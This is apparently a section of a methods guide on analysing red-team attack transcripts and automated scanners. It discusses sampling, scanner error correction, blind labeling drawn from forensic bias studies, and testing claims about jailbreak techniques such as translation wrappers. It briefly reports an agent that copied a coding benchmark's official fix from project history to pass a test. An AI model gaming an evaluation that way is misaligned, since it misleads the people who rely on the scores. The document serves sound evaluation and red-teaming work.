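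Stratified sampling can also save reading time. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), it saves the most human reviews when a model predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others, because people can concentrate on the groups where it predicts poorly. For example, a red team's scanner might be reliable on insults but not on chemistry.

Once a team knows a scanner's error rates, it can correct the raw count. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an elaborate version of this, which combines a few expert labels with many automated ones. The simplest version is:

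true success rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, the scanner flags 1% of attempts, its recall is 45% and its false alarm rate is 0.2%, so the true rate is 1.8%. But error rates may differ on another dataset. If the scanner also flagged 1% of a new dataset but its recall was 30%, the true rate would be 2.7%.

Random and stratified sampling are meant to counter salience bias and biased search. Their main drawback is the time analysts spend reading dull transcripts. The statistical theory is well established, but it guarantees only that transcripts are selected fairly, and analysts can still misjudge the ones they read.

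### How scanners compared with human graders

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) tested scanners built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners looked for four flaws in standard tests of AI agents: access to the answer, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and tasks an agent could pass by guessing. The agents were doing ordinary test tasks, but the scanners' job resembled searching an attack dataset for rare failures.

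Human graders scored transcripts from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or 3 counted as a flaw. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results as in the example above.

| Flaw | Scanner model | Flaws caught | False alarm rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
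| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% |
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 69% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 16% |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% |

Neither model was consistently better. Counting a flag from either scanner raised the share of unclear formats caught to 61%, with a false alarm rate of 13%. The figures for broken tools are especially uncertain because the graders confirmed only 10 cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases for measuring how many flaws a scanner catches. If 10% of transcripts had a flaw, finding 100 cases would require reading about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

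The scanners found serious problems, such as an agent on one coding benchmark that had looked up the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. But they also wrongly flagged almost every transcript from a hacking benchmark, probably because looking for restricted information is part of those tasks. An attack dataset is full of suspicious behavior, so a scanner developed on other material might flag attempts because they look like attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

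The graders may also have been anchored. They could see the scanners' output when they labeled the final set of transcripts, and Schroeder and colleagues found that such suggestions strongly influence labels. The graders had labeled an earlier set, used to develop the scanners, without seeing that output. Graders and scanners agreed more on the final set in seven of eight comparisons on the four-point scale. For GPT-5.4 on unclear answer formats, a version of kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.74. The researchers had tuned the scanners on the earlier set, which should have raised agreement there. However, the two sets came partly from different benchmarks, so anchoring may not explain the rise. The graders also found many cases ambiguous, so their labels are an imperfect standard even without anchoring.

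### Tracing a label back to the transcript

Even a well-validated scanner makes mistakes, and reviewers need a quick way to find them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) presents software that turns a long agent transcript into a timeline of labeled activities and recorded events. Each label links to the part of the transcript it is based on. The software also records which model made each judgment and whether repeated judgments agreed. In an attack dataset, an analyst could go from the label "translation attack" to the messages that prompted it, and a colleague could later check the same evidence.

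Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the software on one AI agent's attempt to write a research paper. A language model labeled each of 580 outputs five times and gave the same research-activity label all five times for 82% of them. The researchers stress that this measures consistency, not accuracy. Only two outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labels may not show all of them, because the model could give each output only one main label. Similarly, if a scanner could give only one label to an attack that combined translation with flattery, it would undercount one of the two techniques.

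Some of Transect's default settings would be risky for attack datasets. If the user doesn't choose which attempts at a task to analyze, Transect takes the earliest successful one, if any, so the failures needed for comparison would be missing. Its built-in activity scanner reads only the first few hundred characters of each message, so it could miss a dangerous detail that comes later. Users can change both settings.

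The links are meant to keep analysts from accepting a scanner's summary uncritically. They require some setup time and many calls to a language model. The demonstration did not test whether they help people reach better conclusions, and similar links in an earlier redesign of an agent display did not clearly improve accuracy.

### Blind labels and independent readers

Forensic scientists have long worried that what examiners already know could bias how they judge evidence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

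Knowing a colleague's conclusion can have a similar effect. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) discuss the only study they know of on second opinions in firearm examination. The odds of the second examiner disagreeing were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind examiners would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real cases whose true answers were unknown, so it cannot show whether the blind examiners were more accurate.

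A reviewer who knows a colleague's conclusion can fail to catch an error in it, as happened in a 2023 proficiency test for firearms examiners. Participants compared four bullets with samples from a gun that had fired none of them. On the three difficult comparisons, 19% of answers wrongly reported a match. One examiner who made this error had asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the examiner's conclusion, agreed with it. Some participants had also assumed that at least one bullet must match. Reviewers of a set of "successful attacks" might likewise expect to find successes in it.

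Blind checks reveal disagreements that a team can then discuss. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that eight of 40 blind firearm checks led to a discussion between the two examiners, who reached agreement every time. Agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the final answer was right, since the more senior or more confident person may have prevailed. An analysis team should therefore keep both original labels as well as the final one.

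Blind first labeling, in which analysts label each item before seeing the scanner's verdict, is meant to reduce anchoring and confirmation bias. It takes little effort to set up because software can hide the verdict until the analyst has entered a label. Gao and colleagues used this order in their language-learning project but did not compare it with any other. The best evidence for blind first labeling is indirect and comes from experiments in which seeing suggestions changed people's labels.

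Having a second person read the transcripts independently is meant to catch individual mistakes and idiosyncratic standards. It doubles the reading time, adding almost seven hours for 400 transcripts that take a minute each. Teams can limit the extra time by using second readers only for a random sample and for the labels that affect the estimate most. The evidence is stronger for this procedure, since averaging separate judgments made the analysts in the ACH trial considerably more accurate.

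### Hiding information or only delaying it

Some forensic laboratories control the order in which examiners receive information, a method called linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners start with the evidence from the crime scene and see material about the suspect only later. The FBI moved towards this approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry attributed the error partly to circular reasoning, in which features of Mayfield's print influenced what examiners saw in the crime-scene print.

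*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method, in which examiners should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For an attack transcript, that would be the conversation and the rules the model was supposed to follow. The attacker's rating, the scanner's label and the claim under investigation about the model's weakness would come later, if at all.

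The best direct test suggests that delaying irrelevant information may not be enough on its own to prevent bias. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most with no experience of such work, assessed a fictional sex offender. Everyone used a standard scale based on age and criminal record, which gave a below-average risk of reoffending. Some also read irrelevant details that made the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after using the scale.

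| When people saw the irrelevant details | Share whose final assessment departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Withholding the details helped, but postponing them made little or no difference. Participants gave their overall assessment only after seeing all their information, so the experiment did not test whether recording an assessment earlier would have protected them. Critics argued that the experiment gave too pessimistic a picture of sequential unmasking, which includes other safeguards. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere describe the full method as promising and their experiment as a first test of one part of it.

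Forensic psychologists often have to read the whole case file, so they can only delay seeing irrelevant information, but red-teaming software can leave some of it out. For example, a reviewer judging whether a response contains working instructions for a poison doesn't need to know which company made the model or who wrote the attack. If reviewers need a scanner's label to check for something they missed, the team can save their first judgment before showing the label and ask for a reason if they change it. The team can then count how often reviewers change their judgments towards the scanner's label.

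Hiding too much context also causes errors. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested sometimes misjudged transcripts because they didn't know what the benchmark allowed. A human reader without the model's rules or the earlier part of the conversation could make the same kind of mistake.

### Written criteria

Written criteria are meant to keep a category's meaning from shifting as analysts read, as happened when the translation category gradually came to include role-play. The criteria take time to write, and every change may require the team to relabel earlier transcripts.

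Gao and colleagues revised broad labeling rules after studying up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each language. Under the new rules, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer implied that the speaker was vegetarian. For the speaker's gender, agreement (kappa) between old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The researchers had deliberately chosen many disputed cases, so the rules would probably change fewer labels in a random sample. Even so, a team that revised its definition of a successful attack between two reports could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model.

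Reviewers also have to understand the criteria. In the bullet test, one examiner guessed because they wrongly believed that their laboratory no longer allowed "inconclusive" as an answer. Reviewers of attack transcripts need an "unclear" option and a few practice cases that show when to use it. The criteria will not remove all disagreement. The graders in the July 2026 study had a detailed scale and still reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

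### Duplicates

Removing duplicates is meant to keep analysts from mistaking one often-repeated attack for many separate findings. Software can easily find exact copies, but finding attacks that differ by a few words requires a similarity threshold, and someone must check that the threshold does not merge attacks that work differently.

Careless removal of near-copies creates a new bias. Suppose a dataset contains many templates, each used 20 times with a 5% chance of success per attempt. If the team keeps one copy of each template and prefers a successful one, about 64% of the remaining attacks will be successes (1 − 0.95²⁰). A safer method is to group the copies and count the attempts and successes in each group. The team should also group copies before dividing transcripts between scanner development and validation. Otherwise, the validation set may contain near-copies of transcripts that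 the team used to improve the scanner, which would make the scanner's score too high.

The arithmetic is sound, but whether grouping duplicates improves analysts' conclusions seems to be untested.

### Counterexamples and fresh attacks

Once an analyst has a specific claim about a weakness, they can target confirmation bias by searching for counterexamples. For the claim that translation helps attackers, the analyst could read 50 random failed translation attempts and 50 successes without translation, which takes less than two hours at one minute each. The failures may show that translation works only for certain topics, and the other successes may share a feature that also explains the translation cases. Experiments on considering the opposite support the general idea, but they did not involve transcripts. As in ACH, the analyst should write down beforehand what would count against the claim.

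Testing the claim on fresh attacks is the strongest safeguard, because it also exposes patterns that came from chance or one attacker's habits. In studies by Johnson and colleagues and by Zgraggen and colleagues, new data exposed many false claims, although neither study involved attacks on language models.

To test the translation claim, someone other than the analyst should choose the requests to send with and without the translation wrapper. Graders should see the responses in random order, though it may be impossible to hide the wrapper from them completely if the response is itself a translation.

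The number of requests needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, the team would need about 435 requests in each form. For a rise from 5% to 30%, about 35 would be enough. These figures assume that the requests are independent, so 435 versions of one template would not be enough. The team also needs access to the same version of the model, which may no longer exist when someone analyzes an old dataset. In that case, the analyst can develop the claim on one part of the dataset and test it on another, with different attackers in each. This guards against chance patterns, but it cannot separate the effect of translation from the effect of what people chose to translate.
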